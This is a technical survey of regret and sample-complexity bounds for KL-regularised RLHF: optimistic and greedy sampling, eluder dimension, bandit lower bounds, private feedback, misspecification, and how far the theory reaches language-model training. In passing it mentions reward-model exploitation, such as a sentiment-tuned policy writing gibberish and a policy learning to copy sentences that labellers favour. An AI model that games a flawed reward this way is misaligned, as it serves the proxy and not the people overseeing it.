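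The proof uses the squared errors that earlier analyses missed. The final policy's shortfall is at most η times the squared reward error, averaged over a Gibbs policy for some blend of the true and estimated rewards. The learner can't sample from that policy, because the true reward is unknown. But if the first stage brings the reward error below 1/η for every response, no such blended policy produces any response more than e⁴ (about 55) times as often as the intermediate policy. Data from the intermediate policy then cover all the responses that matter for the bound. With n samples, the average squared error is about 1/n, so the shortfall is about η/n, and n = η/ε samples reduce it to ε.

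Including the first stage, the total is about

η²D² + η/ε,

multiplied by a factor for the size of the reward class. D² measures coverage. It is the largest possible ratio between the squared disagreement of two reward functions on a single response and their average squared disagreement on the reference policy's responses. In most earlier bounds coverage multiplied the whole sample size, but here it is a separate cost that doesn't grow as ε shrinks.

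At ε = 0.01, 1/ε² is 10,000 and 1/ε is 100, constants aside. The factor η reduces this advantage. Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which says that even with good coverage no algorithm can manage with fewer than about η/ε or 1/ε² samples, whichever is smaller. For small ε this matches what their algorithm achieves. The penalty therefore helps only if ε is smaller than β:

| β | η/ε at ε = 0.01 | 1/ε² at ε = 0.01 | Smaller of the two |
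|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 10,000 | 200 |
| 0.05 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

With a penalty coefficient of 0.05, which is common in RLHF, the rate is five times better than without a penalty, but with the 0.001 used for some reasoning models, it is no better at this level of accuracy.

The result also depends on a strong coverage assumption, because the first stage relies entirely on the reference policy to produce every response whose reward the learner might misjudge. In the example with A and B, D² is about 22,000, so at β = 0.05 the first stage would need about 8.8 million samples, ignoring constants. XPO's bound for the same problem, with C_cov = 2 and ε = 0.01, is about 20,000 samples. D² can be much smaller if the reward functions share enough structure for the learner to infer the rewards of rare responses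 from those of common ones. Otherwise it can be as large as one divided by the probability of the rarest response. If the reference policy's text averages one nat per token, a typical 48-token response has a probability of e^(−48), and D² could exceed 10²⁰.

Zhao and colleagues also give a version that requires coverage only of policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy. Coverage then multiplies the number of samples needed again, making it proportional to the coverage coefficient times η/ε. The allowed divergence is 2η times the largest reward, or 40 nats at η = 20 with rewards up to 1. A policy can stay within that limit and still always give a response that the reference policy would give once in 10¹⁷ times.

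They tested the method on synthetic problems with five possible responses and ten-dimensional prompts. The final policy was much closer to the best one when half of the samples came from the intermediate policy than when all of them came from the reference policy. The strength of the penalty also strongly affected how many samples the learner needed. Both results agree with the theory, but a good response is easy to find among only five, so these problems are a weak test of what happens when coverage is poor.

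By the end of 2024, a learner could get the 1/ε rate if its reference policy already covered the responses it needed, or it could explore beyond that policy at the old rate of 1/ε². In a 2025 paper, Zhao and colleagues asked whether it could explore at the 1/ε rate, which would make the penalised problem easier than the ordinary one in the online setting, with no added assumption about coverage.

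## Proofs that the penalty speeds up online learning

A learner that maximises reward alone can lose an amount proportional to the error in its reward estimate. Under a KL penalty, once the error is small, the loss is proportional to the square of the error. A typical error after t rounds is about 1/√t, so over T rounds the losses add up to about 2√T without the penalty and about log T with it. Zhao and colleagues (2025) used this idea to prove that, for learners that have to explore, the penalised problem is easier than the unpenalised one even without an assumption about coverage.

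### Why small errors cost so little

A small error changes a penalised policy only slightly, so the policy stays close to the best mixture. The objective is flat near that mixture, so the change lowers it very little.

Let e(y) be the error in the estimated reward of response y. For small errors, the Gibbs policy of the estimate falls short of the best policy by about

(η/2) × Var(e),

where the variance is over the best policy's responses. An error that is the same for every response costs nothing, since adding a constant to all rewards doesn't change the Gibbs policy. For the earlier learner that overrated the better of two answers by 0.1 at η = 2, the formula gives 0.881 × 0.119 × 0.1² = 0.00105, close to the exact shortfall of 0.00095.

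The factor η limits the benefit. The shortfall can't exceed twice the largest error, however weak the penalty is, so a bound of ηe² is an improvement only when e is smaller than about 1/η, which is β. If the error is 1/√n after n observations of a response, reducing it to β takes about η² observations, which is 400 at β = 0.05 and a million at β = 0.001. Until then, the penalised problem is about as hard as the ordinary one.

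### KL-UCB

Zhao and colleagues call their algorithm KL-UCB. UCB stands for *upper confidence bound*, a standard bandit method that rates each action by the highest reward that is still plausible given the data. The learner starts with N candidate reward functions, with values between 0 and 1, and sees one noisy score per round. The proof assumes that the true reward function is one of the candidates.

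After each round, the learner picks the candidate that best fits all the scores so far, by least squares. It then adds a bonus to the estimated reward of every response, in proportion to its uncertainty

U(x,y) = max |R₁(x,y) − R₂(x,y)| / √(c + Σ_i [R₁(x_i,y_i) − R₂(x_i,y_i)]²),

where c is a small constant, the sum runs over past rounds, and the maximum is over pairs of candidates that still fit the data. The uncertainty is high if two candidates agree on everything the learner has seen but disagree about this response. No bonus exceeds 1, the full range of the rewards. The next policy is the Gibbs policy for the estimate plus the bonus, and the learner samples its next response from that policy.

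The formula becomes much simpler if there is one prompt and K responses with unrelated rewards. For this case, Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, use a bonus of

√(2 log(TK/δ) / n)

for a response that the learner has tried n times, where δ is again the accepted chance of failure. They also clip the total of estimate and bonus to the range from 0 to 1.

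This bonus solves the earlier problem, in which the reference policy gives the good response B once in 22,000 times. The other response, A, is worth 0, B is worth 1, and η is 20. Untried responses get the top score of 1, so the learner starts by following the reference policy and almost always gives A. A's score falls as the learner keeps trying it. When it reaches 0.5, the difference in scores multiplies the odds of B by e^10, about 22,000, and the learner gives B half the time. With T = 10,000 and δ = 0.1, that happens after roughly 100 tries of A.

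### From squared errors to a logarithm

The proof for KL-UCB first bounds the loss in a single round. Let e(y) now be the amount by which the estimate plus bonus exceeds the true reward. Consider the rewards r* + λe, which change from the true reward at λ = 0 to the learner's optimistic estimate at λ = 1, and let π_λ be the Gibbs policy for each. The shortfall of π_λ is zero at λ = 0, and its rate of increase is

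ηλ Var_λ(e),

where the variance is over the responses of π_λ. This rate is itself zero at λ = 0, because the objective is flat at its optimum. By the mean value theorem, the total shortfall at λ = 1 equals this rate at some λ between 0 and 1. A variance is never larger than the average square, so the shortfall is at most ηλ times the average of e² under π_λ.

However, the learner doesn't sample from that intermediate policy. Its data come from its own policies, and only there can it be sure that errors shrink. In their 2024 paper, Zhao and colleagues dealt with this by assuming good coverage. In KL-UCB, optimism takes the place of that assumption. With high probability, the bonus is large enough that no response's optimistic estimate is below its true reward, so e is never negative. Raising λ then shifts probability toward responses with larger errors and therefore larger squares. The bound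 is highest at λ = 1, where π_λ is the learner's own policy, which gives

shortfall ≤ η × average of e² under the learner's policy.

Without optimism, this inequality can fail badly. Suppose the learner in the example with A and B wrongly believes that B is worth 0. It then gives B once in 22,000 times, so the average squared error under its own policy is 1/22,000. Multiplying this by η = 20 gives 0.0009, but the true shortfall is 0.5. The learner rarely gives a response it underrates, so that response adds little to the error the learner can measure.

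What remains is to add up the rounds. With high probability e is at most twice the bonus, so total regret is at most 4η times the sum of the squared bonuses. The *eluder dimension* limits this sum. Zhao and colleagues define it as the largest possible total of min(1, U²) over T rounds, for any sequence of prompts and responses. It is small if a few observations settle the remaining disagreements among the candidates. For K unrelated responses, each response contributes about 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, and the total is about K log T. Writing d_E for the eluder dimension, the final bound is

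Regret(T) ≤ constant × η d_E log(NT/δ).

The result is often described as logarithmic regret, but for K unrelated responses d_E also grows like log T, so the bound grows like log² T.

The bound also implies that about η d_E log N/ε samples are enough to find a policy within ε of the best, up to logarithmic factors. For A and B at ε = 0.01, η times the number of responses divided by ε is 4,000. The figure was about 20,000 for XPO and 8.8 million for the first stage of two-stage sampling, again without constants and logarithms.

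### Decisions over several steps

The same paper extends the result to problems in which the learner acts H times in a row and each action affects the next situation. The algorithm, KL-LSVI-UCB, estimates the value of each action, which is the expected penalised reward from that step to the end. It works backwards from the last step, adding a bonus at each step.

Proofs for ordinary reinforcement learning break the loss into a sum of estimation errors, one for each step, and these errors aren't squared. Zhao and colleagues instead compare a series of mixed policies, where the h-th follows the learner's policy for the first h steps and the best policy afterwards. Neighbouring policies in the series differ at only one step, so the difference in their values is the loss in a one-step problem whose reward is the value of the best continuation. The squared-error bound therefore applies to each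 difference.

Each value estimate includes the errors of all later steps, so the square is of a sum of up to H errors. This adds a factor of H², and the regret is at most proportional to

η H² d_E log(NTH/δ),

where d_E now adds up the eluder dimensions of all H steps and N also counts the possible bonus functions. The bound assumes that total value, rather than the reward of each step, lies between 0 and 1. It also needs a stronger assumption about the candidates, *Bellman completeness*. If the learner takes any candidate for the next step's values and works back one step, the result must also be a candidate. Zhao and colleagues describe the extra dependence on H as the price of the logarithmic bound and leave improving it to future work.

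### Sampling without a bonus

KL-UCB is hard to run with a neural network, because its bonus requires a search over pairs of reward functions for every response. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proved that a learner can leave out the bonus. In each round, the algorithm draws one response from its current policy and one from the reference policy, obtains a preference between them, and refits the reward by maximum likelihood. The next policy is the Gibbs policy for that estimate, with no adjustment for uncertainty. This is called *greedy sampling*, although the policy is still random.

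In an ordinary bandit, a greedy learner can permanently drop a good action if the first few tries give low rewards by chance. The KL penalty prevents this because, with rewards between 0 and 1, a Gibbs policy keeps every response's probability within a factor of e^η of its probability under the reference policy. At η = 1, a response that the reference policy gives 10% of the time keeps a probability of at least 3.7%, however low its estimated reward. The learner therefore keeps collecting data on it and eventually corrects the estimate.

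The same limits replace optimism in the proof. The shortfall still depends on the squared error under an intermediate Gibbs policy that the learner doesn't use. But both that policy and the learner's own are within a factor of e^η of the reference policy, so neither can give a response more than e^(2η) times as often as the other. The squared error under the intermediate policy is then at most e^(2η) times the squared error under the learner's policy. Since comparisons reveal only differences in reward, the proof uses the error in the difference between two responses. The resulting regret bound is

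4η e^(2η+1) d_E log(NT/δ).

The theorem in the main text gives the extra factor as e^η, but the proof in the appendix gives e^(2η), the factor shown here. It is 7.4 at η = 1, 55 at η = 2 and 2 × 10^17 at η = 20, which makes the bound useless.

Wu and colleagues say it is unclear whether this extra dependence on η is fundamental. The example with A and B, where B's reference probability is e^(−η/2), suggests that some of it is. A greedy learner that starts with equal estimates for both responses and draws two responses per round takes about e^(η/2)/2 rounds to draw its first B, with regret of about 0.5 in each round. Its total regret is then about e^(η/2)/4, or 5,500 at η = 20. A better proof might reduce the exponent, but no proof could remove the exponential growth from a bound that covers every problem and every starting estimate.

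Wu and colleagues also cover preferences that no reward function can describe. Judges might on the whole prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and three scores can't express that circle. In this *general preference model*, the aim is the equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete to be preferred and each pays a KL penalty. The equilibrium policy has the Gibbs form too:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(η × probability that y beats a response from π*).

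Because that probability also lies between 0 and 1, the same limits on the policy hold, and greedy sampling again has logarithmic regret. According to Wu and colleagues, the best earlier result for this model implied only √T regret. However, the proof has a larger factor here, which grows like e^(9η), because an error in the estimated preferences also changes how the opponent plays.

Wu and colleagues ran simulations with six possible responses and found that greedy sampling had almost the same regret as optimistic methods, though slightly more in later rounds. They made this comparison at η = 1 and tested greedy sampling alone at η = 2 and 3. At penalties this strong, the theory predicts that leaving out the bonus does little harm.

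### Removing the eluder dimension

The eluder dimension can be enormous. Take a million candidate reward functions, each of which gives 1 to a single response of its own and 0 to every other. Each new response can surprise the learner, so the eluder dimension is about a million if the run is long enough, while log N is only 13.8. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, proved a bound for greedy sampling that doesn't contain the eluder dimension:

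Regret(T) ≤ constant × η e^(2η) log T log(NT/δ).

For numerical scores, their algorithm is KL-UCB without the bonus. The proof relies on the learner's policies all being similar. By round t, the current estimate's mean squared errors under the past policies add up to at most about log(NT/δ), or about log(NT/δ)/t per round. The intermediate policy gives no response more than e^(2η) times as often as any past policy did, and new prompts come from the same distribution as old ones, so the estimate's mean squared error under the intermediate policy is at most about e^(2η) log(NT/δ)/t. Summing 1/t over the rounds gives the factor log T. The eluder dimension allows for the worst possible sequence of prompts and responses, which a Gibbs policy with a strong penalty would be very unlikely to produce.

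Under a strong penalty, a learner can do well without finding the one good response in a million, because it has little to gain from finding it. If the reference policy gives all million responses equally often and η = 1, the best policy gives the good one only about 2.7 times in a million. A learner that never finds it and follows the reference policy loses about 0.0000007 per round, or 0.7 over a million rounds.

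Which method has the better guarantee depends on the penalty strength. Leaving constants aside, the greedy bound is smaller than KL-UCB's when e^(2η) log T is less than the eluder dimension. For a million rounds, this requires an eluder dimension above about 100 at η = 1, 750 at η = 2 and 300,000 at η = 5. With a weak penalty (large η), KL-UCB therefore has the better guarantee in almost any problem. Wang and colleagues extend this comparison to preference data, under the Bradley-Terry model and the general preference model, and find the same trade-off.

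### Upper and lower bounds for K responses

An upper bound on regret doesn't show how much regret is unavoidable. The clearest answer so far is for the simplest case, the *K-armed bandit*, with one prompt and K responses, or "arms". Ji and colleagues proved that the regret of KL-UCB is at most of order

ηK log² T when η ≤ √(T/K), and √(KT log T) when η is larger.

The general bound of Zhao and colleagues would give ηK² log² T here, so the new analysis saves a factor of K.

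The main difficulty in the proof is that the learner picks arms at random. The squared error for an arm is about 1/n after n tries, apart from a logarithm. If we add up 1/n for the arms the learner tries, each arm contributes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, and the total for K arms over T rounds is about K log T. But the shortfall depends on the average of 1/n over all the arms the policy might have picked in each round. The two totals are equal on average, but a standard inequality guarantees only that they differ by at most about √T in a single run, which is too weak to show the benefit of the penalty. Ji and colleagues show that the difference is much smaller, at most about √X, where X is the average-based total, because the terms shrink as the tries accumulate. Then X is at most about K log T + √X, so it is at most of order K log T.

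If K = 10, T = 10⁸ and η = 1, then log T is 18.4 and ηK log² T is about 3,400. The ordinary rate √(KT) is about 31,600, so the penalty reduces the formula by a factor of about nine, constants aside. With the same K and η, ηK log² T is larger than √(KT) until about 230,000 rounds.

The difference comes from arms with nearly equal rewards. With K = 10 arms and T = 10⁸ rounds, a learner that tries the arms equally often can't reliably detect a gap in reward smaller than about √(K/T), or 0.00032. Without a penalty, choosing the worse of two arms separated by that gap in every round loses about 32,000 in total reward. With a penalty at η = 1, the loss per round is at most about the square of the gap, 10⁻⁷, which adds up to 10. Ordinary bandit algorithms also have logarithmic regret when the gap between the best arm and the rest is large, but their bounds get worse as the gap shrinks, while the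 bound for the penalised problem holds for every gap.

For their lower bound when η ≤ √(T/K), Ji and colleagues needed problems on which every algorithm does badly. The classical construction uses two problems that differ in the reward of a single arm. Under a strong penalty, it gives a regret of only order η. A good policy stays close to the reference policy, here uniform, and picks that arm only about 1/K of the time, so a mistake about the arm adds little regret. Ji and colleagues instead made half of the arms uncertain, each with a reward of either ½ + Δ or ½ − Δ. If Δ is √(K/t), then after t rounds an algorithm still can't determine which reward a constant fraction of these arms have. Each wrong guess adds about ηΔ²/K to the regret per round, so about K wrong guesses add ηΔ², or ηK/t.

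This choice of Δ changes with t, whereas the rewards of a bandit have to stay the same throughout. Ji and colleagues therefore draw the rewards at random from a whole interval, which contains pairs of values at the right distance for every t. Adding up ηK/t from round η²K to round T then gives a lower bound of order

ηK log(T/(η²K)).

The sum starts at η²K because each arm has by then had about η² tries, which is when squared errors begin to help. If T < η²K, or equivalently η > √(T/K), no algorithm can guarantee a regret below about √(KT), up to a factor of log K. With ten arms and 10⁸ rounds, this limit applies once η exceeds about 3,162.

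For η = 1, the lower bound is about 160 and the upper bound is about 3,400. Apart from constants, they differ by a factor of log T, which Ji and colleagues suspect arises mainly because their upper bound has to hold with high probability in all rounds at once. For η = 20, the bounds are about 2,000 and 68,000. The ordinary 31,600 lies between them, so they don't determine how much the penalty helps at that strength over a run of this length.

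They also ran KL-UCB on four-armed bandits for a million rounds. Without regularisation, the highest regret across their test problems grew like √t after the first hundred rounds. With η between 5 and 500, growth slowed as the run went on, and slowed more for smaller η. The weakest penalty they tried, η = 500, was at the edge of the faster regime, since √(T/K) is exactly 500 here.

All of these bounds apply to regret on the penalised objective. Ji and colleagues warn that an algorithm with logarithmic regret in this sense may do poorly on reward alone. In the example with two equally likely answers and η = 2, the policy that maximises the penalised objective has zero regret, but it gives the worse answer 12% of the time. It therefore loses 0.12 points of reward per round, or 12,000 over 100,000 rounds.

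### Private feedback

The logarithmic rate also holds if people conceal their true preferences. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, study a scheme in which each person's label may be flipped at random before the learner receives it. The label stays unchanged with probability α = e^ρ/(e^ρ + 1), which is 73% at ρ = 1, and a smaller ρ means more privacy. No single label then reveals much about the person who gave it, but the learner knows α and can still estimate the reward from many labels.

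In the offline setting, n private labels are worth about (2α − 1)² n ordinary ones. At ρ = 1 that is 21%, so the learner needs nearly five times as many. In the online setting, their optimistic algorithm has a regret of order

d_E log(NT)/(e^ρ − 1)²,

with η treated as a constant and d_E as a version of the eluder dimension for pairs of responses. Going from ρ = 1 to ρ = 0.1 makes the bound about 270 times as large, but it still grows only logarithmically with T. The formula makes sense only when ρ is not too large. As ρ grows it falls to zero, whereas the learner would still have the regret of learning from unflipped labels. The analysis also covers that case, which gives an optimistic alternative to greedy sampling for ordinary preference data.

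### The bounds side by side

The table leaves out constants and δ, the accepted chance of failure. N is the number of candidate reward or preference functions, and d_E is the eluder dimension as each paper defines it. Every result except those for K arms assumes that the true function is among the candidates. The lower bound in the first row comes from the 2024 paper by Zhao and colleagues.

| Result | Feedback and main assumption | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound |
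|---|---|---|---|
| KL-UCB, Zhao and colleagues | Scores; small eluder dimension | η d_E log(NT) | η log N, without growth in T |
| KL-LSVI-UCB, Zhao and colleagues | Scores over H steps; Bellman completeness | η H² d_E log(NTH) | No matching bound |
| Greedy sampling, Wu and colleagues | Bradley-Terry preferences; small eluder dimension | η e^(2η) d_E log(NT) | No matching bound |
| Greedy sampling, Wu and colleagues | General preferences; small eluder dimension | η³ e^(9η) d_E log(NT) for large η | No matching bound |
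| Greedy sampling, Wang and colleagues | Scores; prompts from a fixed distribution | η e^(2η) log T log(NT) | No matching bound |
| Private feedback, Wu and colleagues | Randomly flipped preferences; small eluder dimension | d_E log(NT)/(e^ρ − 1)² | Matching bound for the offline setting only |
| KL-UCB, Ji and colleagues | Scores; K arms, η ≤ √(T/K) | ηK log² T | ηK log(T/(η²K)) |
| KL-UCB, Ji and colleagues | Scores; K arms, η ≥ √(T/K) | √(KT log T) | √(KT)/log K |

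## How far the online guarantees reach real training

The logarithmic bounds assume that the learner optimises the penalised objective, receives honest feedback on its own responses, has the true reward function among its candidates and samples exactly from a Gibbs policy. Language-model training departs from all of these assumptions to some degree.

### From penalised regret to reward

Ji and colleagues warn of a gap between penalised regret and regret on reward alone. Its size depends on how rare the best response is under the reference policy. If the reference policy gives that response with probability p, a policy that always gives it has a penalised reward equal to the maximum reward minus β log(1/p). The Gibbs policy's penalised reward is at least as high, so its average reward is within β log(1/p) of the maximum. If p is 1 in 22,000, log(1/p) is about 10, and the Gibbs policy's average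 reward is at most 0.5 below the maximum at β = 0.05 and at most 0.01 below it at β = 0.001.

As in the offline setting, the faster rate does not help someone who wants only reward, because weakening the penalty raises the regret bound. If the bound for KL-UCB is ηA, regret on reward alone is at most ηA + T log(1/p)/η. The best choice of η reduces this to 2√(A T log(1/p)), which is the ordinary √T rate apart from logarithms.

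A very strong penalty makes the bounds look good, but the reference policy may then be accurate enough without any data. The guarantee in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) has an exponential factor that grows with the number of steps H. Setting η to about 1/H² controls this factor, but it also strengthens the penalty and so changes the objective. With ten steps, η would be about 0.01. If total reward lies between 0 and 1, the reference policy is then already within 0.00125 of the best penalised score.

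### Scoring only the top response

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, uses a different measure of success called *temperature-zero regret*. It is the true reward lost by choosing the response that the fitted reward model ranks highest instead of the best response, regardless of the policy's probabilities. This measure suits systems that use a reward model to select among outputs.

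By this measure, the total regret of greedy sampling stays below a constant however long the run lasts. With n offline comparisons of the reference policy's responses, expected regret falls like e^(−cn) for some constant c. Kang assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates, and that every candidate scores its best response at least a fixed margin above all others. The learner then chooses wrongly only if a clearly wrong reward function fits the data best, and the chance of that falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. The expected number of mistakes is therefore finite even in an endless run.

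The speed comes from the margin rather than the penalty. η doesn't appear in the offline theorem, because the learner only fits a reward to the reference policy's data and takes the top response. Online, the penalty keeps the learner collecting data on every response, but the constant also depends on it. With pairwise comparisons and centred rewards between −0.5 and 0.5, the constant grows at least as fast as e^(4η), which is about 160,000 at η = 3 and 5 × 10³⁴ at η = 20.

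The margin is also hard to reconcile with free text, where two answers that differ by a comma probably have almost the same reward. Kang interprets it as a separation between responses that users can tell apart, but the theorem as stated doesn't group near-duplicates. No one can search all possible texts for the top-ranked one, and a thorough search would risk overoptimisation.

### Honest feedback that keeps arriving

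The theorems assume feedback that is noisy but right on average, so the learner can correct a mistake by trying the response again. Most RLHF runs instead optimise a frozen reward model, and querying it again won't expose its errors. A logarithmic bound for such a run could at most describe how quickly the policy approaches the reward model's optimum, and would not limit the harm from errors in the reward model.

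Fresh human labels only partly solve this problem. If labellers favour copied sentences, as Ziegler and colleagues suspected theirs did, a policy that learns to copy counts as a success under the theorems.

Mathematics training with rule-checked answers fits the assumption about feedback much better, because every new response gets an accurate score. But these runs use very weak penalties. R1-Zero's β of 0.001 makes η 1,000, so the faster regime for K arms begins only after η²K rounds, or a million rounds for each possible response. These runs also update the policy directly from the scores, whereas the algorithms in the theorems first fit a reward estimate to all the data so far.

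### When no candidate reward is right

Honest feedback can also fail to produce an accurate reward model if the model is too simple to represent the true reward. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, study this case. Let ζ be the largest error that the best candidate makes on any response to any prompt. Their bound is

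Regret(T) ≤ constant × η [d_E log(NT/δ) + Tζ²].

The first term is the bound for KL-UCB, and the second accounts for the missing reward function. The algorithm is KL-UCB with ζ added to every bonus, which is meant to keep the learner optimistic even when the best candidate underrates a response by as much as ζ. The proof then squares the bonuses as before, which adds an extra ζ² in each of T rounds, for a total of Tζ².

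Regret therefore grows in proportion to T again, however small ζ is. At η = 20, constants aside, the bound allows a loss of 0.002 per round if ζ is 0.01 and 0.2 per round if ζ is 0.1, and more feedback doesn't reduce this loss. Squaring ζ helps only if ζ is small compared with β, since a Gibbs policy whose reward estimate is off by at most ζ everywhere already can't fall short by more than 2ζ.

The bonus in the theorem also seems too small for the proof. The constant c in the uncertainty formula must be at least about Tζ², but the coefficient that multiplies the uncertainty grows only like √log(NT/δ). Suppose T is a million, ζ is 0.05 and the logarithm is 30. Constants aside, the bonus in the first round is at most √(30/2,500) + 0.05 = 0.16, but a learner without data can underrate a response by as much as 1. Its estimate could then fall below the true reward even with the bonus added, whereas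 the proof requires an optimistic estimate. A coefficient large enough to fix this would multiply the Tζ² term in the regret bound by about d_E. With d_E = 100 and η = 20, an error of 0.01 would increase regret by up to 0.2 per round instead of 0.002.

Even without this problem, ζ is hard to keep small, because it depends on the worst error anywhere. A reward model can be accurate on ordinary text and badly wrong about gibberish, like the review classifier that Ziegler and colleagues used. A single response with an error close to 1 makes ζ close to 1, and the bound then exceeds ηT, which is no guarantee when η is 1 or more. The algorithm also requires ζ as an input. If ζ is unknown, Hong and colleagues suggest running versions with different guesses and using a standard procedure to choose among them, which adds some regret.

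In problems with H steps, the error term becomes ηH³Tζ², which is a thousand times larger for ten steps than for one. Two extensions remain for future work: allowing heavy-tailed reward errors, and measuring error only on the responses a policy gives.

### Penalty strength and reward scale

InstructGPT performed best with β between 0.01 and 0.02, which puts η between 50 and 100. At η = 50, the factor e^(2η) in the greedy bounds is about 3 × 10⁴³, which makes those bounds too large to guarantee anything. The optimistic bounds grow only in proportion to η, but with ten arms and η = 50, the ηK log² T bound drops below the ordinary √(KT) bound only after about 6.5 billion rounds, ignoring constants.

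These comparisons assume rewards between 0 and 1. On other scales, the η in the theorems corresponds to the range of the rewards divided by β. If a reward model's scores span 4 points, a β of 0.02 is equivalent to an η of 200. If all the responses to a prompt score within 0.1 of one another, the same β is equivalent to an η of only 5.

Rewards learned from preference data can't be rescaled freely, because the Bradley-Terry model fixes how often judges prefer one response to another for a given difference in reward. Rewards between 0 and 1 imply that judges never prefer one response to another more than 73% of the time. If they prefer the best response to the worst 99% of the time, the range is 4.6 points, and a β of 0.02 is equivalent to an η of 230.

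The number of arms is a larger obstacle. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more than 10¹¹² possible texts of 24 tokens. A reference policy that averages one nat of entropy per token has only about e²⁴, or 26 billion, typical texts, but even if we count only those, the faster regime at η = 50 would begin after about 7 × 10¹³ rounds on a single prompt. The result for K arms explains why the penalty helps, but the result can't be applied directly to free text. The general bounds replace K with the eluder dimension and the number of candidates. These bounds are useful only if feedback on some texts determines the rewards of many others, and the theorems don't show that this holds for large neural reward models.

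Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, prove a greedy bound without the exponential factor. They describe each response by d known features and assume that an unknown matrix combines the features of two responses into a preference probability. This model allows circular preferences. As in the general preference model, the aim is the equilibrium of a game between two policies. Leaving out minor factors, the regret is at most the smaller of

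η d⁴ log² T / C_min and d² √(T / C_min),

where C_min depends on how well the available responses cover the directions of feature space.

The proof avoids the step that introduced the exponential factor, which was moving from one policy's responses to another's. Any policy wins half the time against itself, whatever the matrix, so errors in the estimated matrix matter only to the extent that the opponent's best reply differs from the learner's policy. Under a strongly convex penalty, the two differ by at most about √(ηX), where X is the learner's shortfall. X is then at most about √(ηX) times the estimation error, plus the error squared. Solving for X gives a bound of order η times the squared error averaged over the learner's own responses, for η above 1.

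The coverage assumption probably accounts for much of the improvement. In the earlier example where the reference policy gives B once in 22,000 times, a greedy learner must still wait for B to appear, so either C_min would be tiny or the assumption would exclude the example. The logarithmic expression also grows steeply with d. With d = 10, η = 20 and C_min = 0.1, it falls below the √T expression only after about 4 × 10¹³ rounds.

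Lee and colleagues' proof of the fast rate also works for any strongly convex penalty, not only KL. An entropy bonus is one such penalty, but it didn't stop Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment model from writing gibberish. A penalty can therefore speed up learning in theory without keeping the policy near natural language.

### The cost of sampling

The online algorithms sample from the exact Gibbs policy for their current reward estimate, whereas a training run takes a limited number of gradient steps towards it. A policy that is 1 nat from the best one loses β per round, by the shortfall identity. If training stopped 1 nat short in every round, regret at β = 0.02 would reach 2,000 after 100,000 rounds, even with a perfect reward estimate.

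Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure data by the number of rewards the learner requests and computation by the number of responses it draws from the model. The learner knows about a response only after drawing it. Their analysis covers policies of the form π_ref(y) e^(⟨θ,φ(y)⟩/β), normalised, where φ(y) is a vector of d features and θ is a vector of weights. Training such a policy corresponds roughly to training only the last layer of a network.

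Exploration can reduce the number of rewards a learner needs, but not the number of draws. Let C be the largest factor by which the best policy raises any response's probability above its reference probability. In the worst case, a learner that requests rewards for fewer than an eighth of all possible responses must draw at least about

min{C, e^(1/(2β))}

responses, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and d is at least 1/β³. At β = 0.05, the second term is about 22,000. The proof hides one good response that the reference policy rarely gives. The learner can either keep drawing from the reference policy until that response appears, or search for weights θ that make it likely, which takes exponentially long in d.

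The SpannerSampling algorithm keeps the number of reward requests small. It first draws many pairs of responses from the reference policy and requests rewards only for pairs whose feature difference points in a direction it hasn't yet covered. It then alternates between fitting the reward and drawing new responses by rejection sampling from the reference policy. It treats the estimated reward difference as zero in poorly covered directions, so an unreliable estimate can't make rejection sampling extremely slow.

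For ε below β and rewards between 0 and 1, SpannerSampling needs about d²/(βε) rewards. This is again the fast 1/ε rate, and it does not depend on C. The number of draws is proportional to C/β² times the square of the number of rewards. With d = 10, β = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, that is about 200,000 rewards and 1.6 × 10¹³ × C draws, leaving out constants and logarithms. After training, each answer still takes about C draws from the reference model, which is about 22,000 draws per answer if C is 22,000.

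Foster and colleagues also prove that any algorithm that explores only with policies of the form above needs this kind of extra sampling to be efficient in both data and computation. The proof assumes the randomised exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture in complexity theory. The result covers XPO and other methods that explore by changing the training loss. It is a worst-case result about constructed problems, so XPO could still run well on ordinary ones.

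Exploring token by token may be much more efficient. If the best policy at most doubles the probability of each token, C can be as large as 2⁴⁸, or about 3 × 10¹⁴, for a 48-token response. A token-by-token version of SpannerSampling depends on the factor of 2 instead of C. However, it assumes that the best policy has the same simple form at every token, and a reward that is linear in the features doesn't guarantee this. Foster and colleagues regard this version as a proof of concept.

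### What the experiments tested

The language-model experiments that accompany this theory, by Xiong and colleagues and by Xie and colleagues, don't isolate the effect of the penalty. The experiments closest to the theorems use simulated bandits with a few responses.

Wu and colleagues saw greedy sampling nearly match optimism in simulations, but only the Bradley-Terry version used bonuses for uncertainty. For general preferences, they found the existing optimistic method too hard to run, so they drew one or three candidates from the learner's current policy and used the best as the second response. With one candidate, this is the same as drawing again from the policy. Even three candidates are unlikely to include responses that the policy rarely gives, so the general-preference simulations were a weak test of whether optimism helps.

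Kang used the same kind of problem, with six responses, a uniform reference policy, 200 rounds and η between 1 and 3. Over 50 runs at each setting, temperature-zero regret per round fell to almost zero well before round 100. In the offline experiment, with up to 1,000 comparisons, exponential decay fitted the average regret better than 1/n decay (R² of 0.875 against 0.656 on a logarithmic scale).

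Kang deliberately chose an easy problem: the first randomly generated one, after 46 rejections, in which the best response led the second-best by at least 0.2 points for every prompt. The average lead was 1.9 points, enough for judges to prefer the best response 87% of the time. The fitted class also included a reward function that rates all six responses equally, which violates the theorem's margin condition. The simulation therefore illustrates the predicted pattern without meeting the theorem's assumptions.

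Ji and colleagues tested the widest range of penalties, but with only four arms. A comparable test on language models would collect fresh labels from a gold reward model at several values of β and count the labels each run needed to get close to its own penalised optimum.
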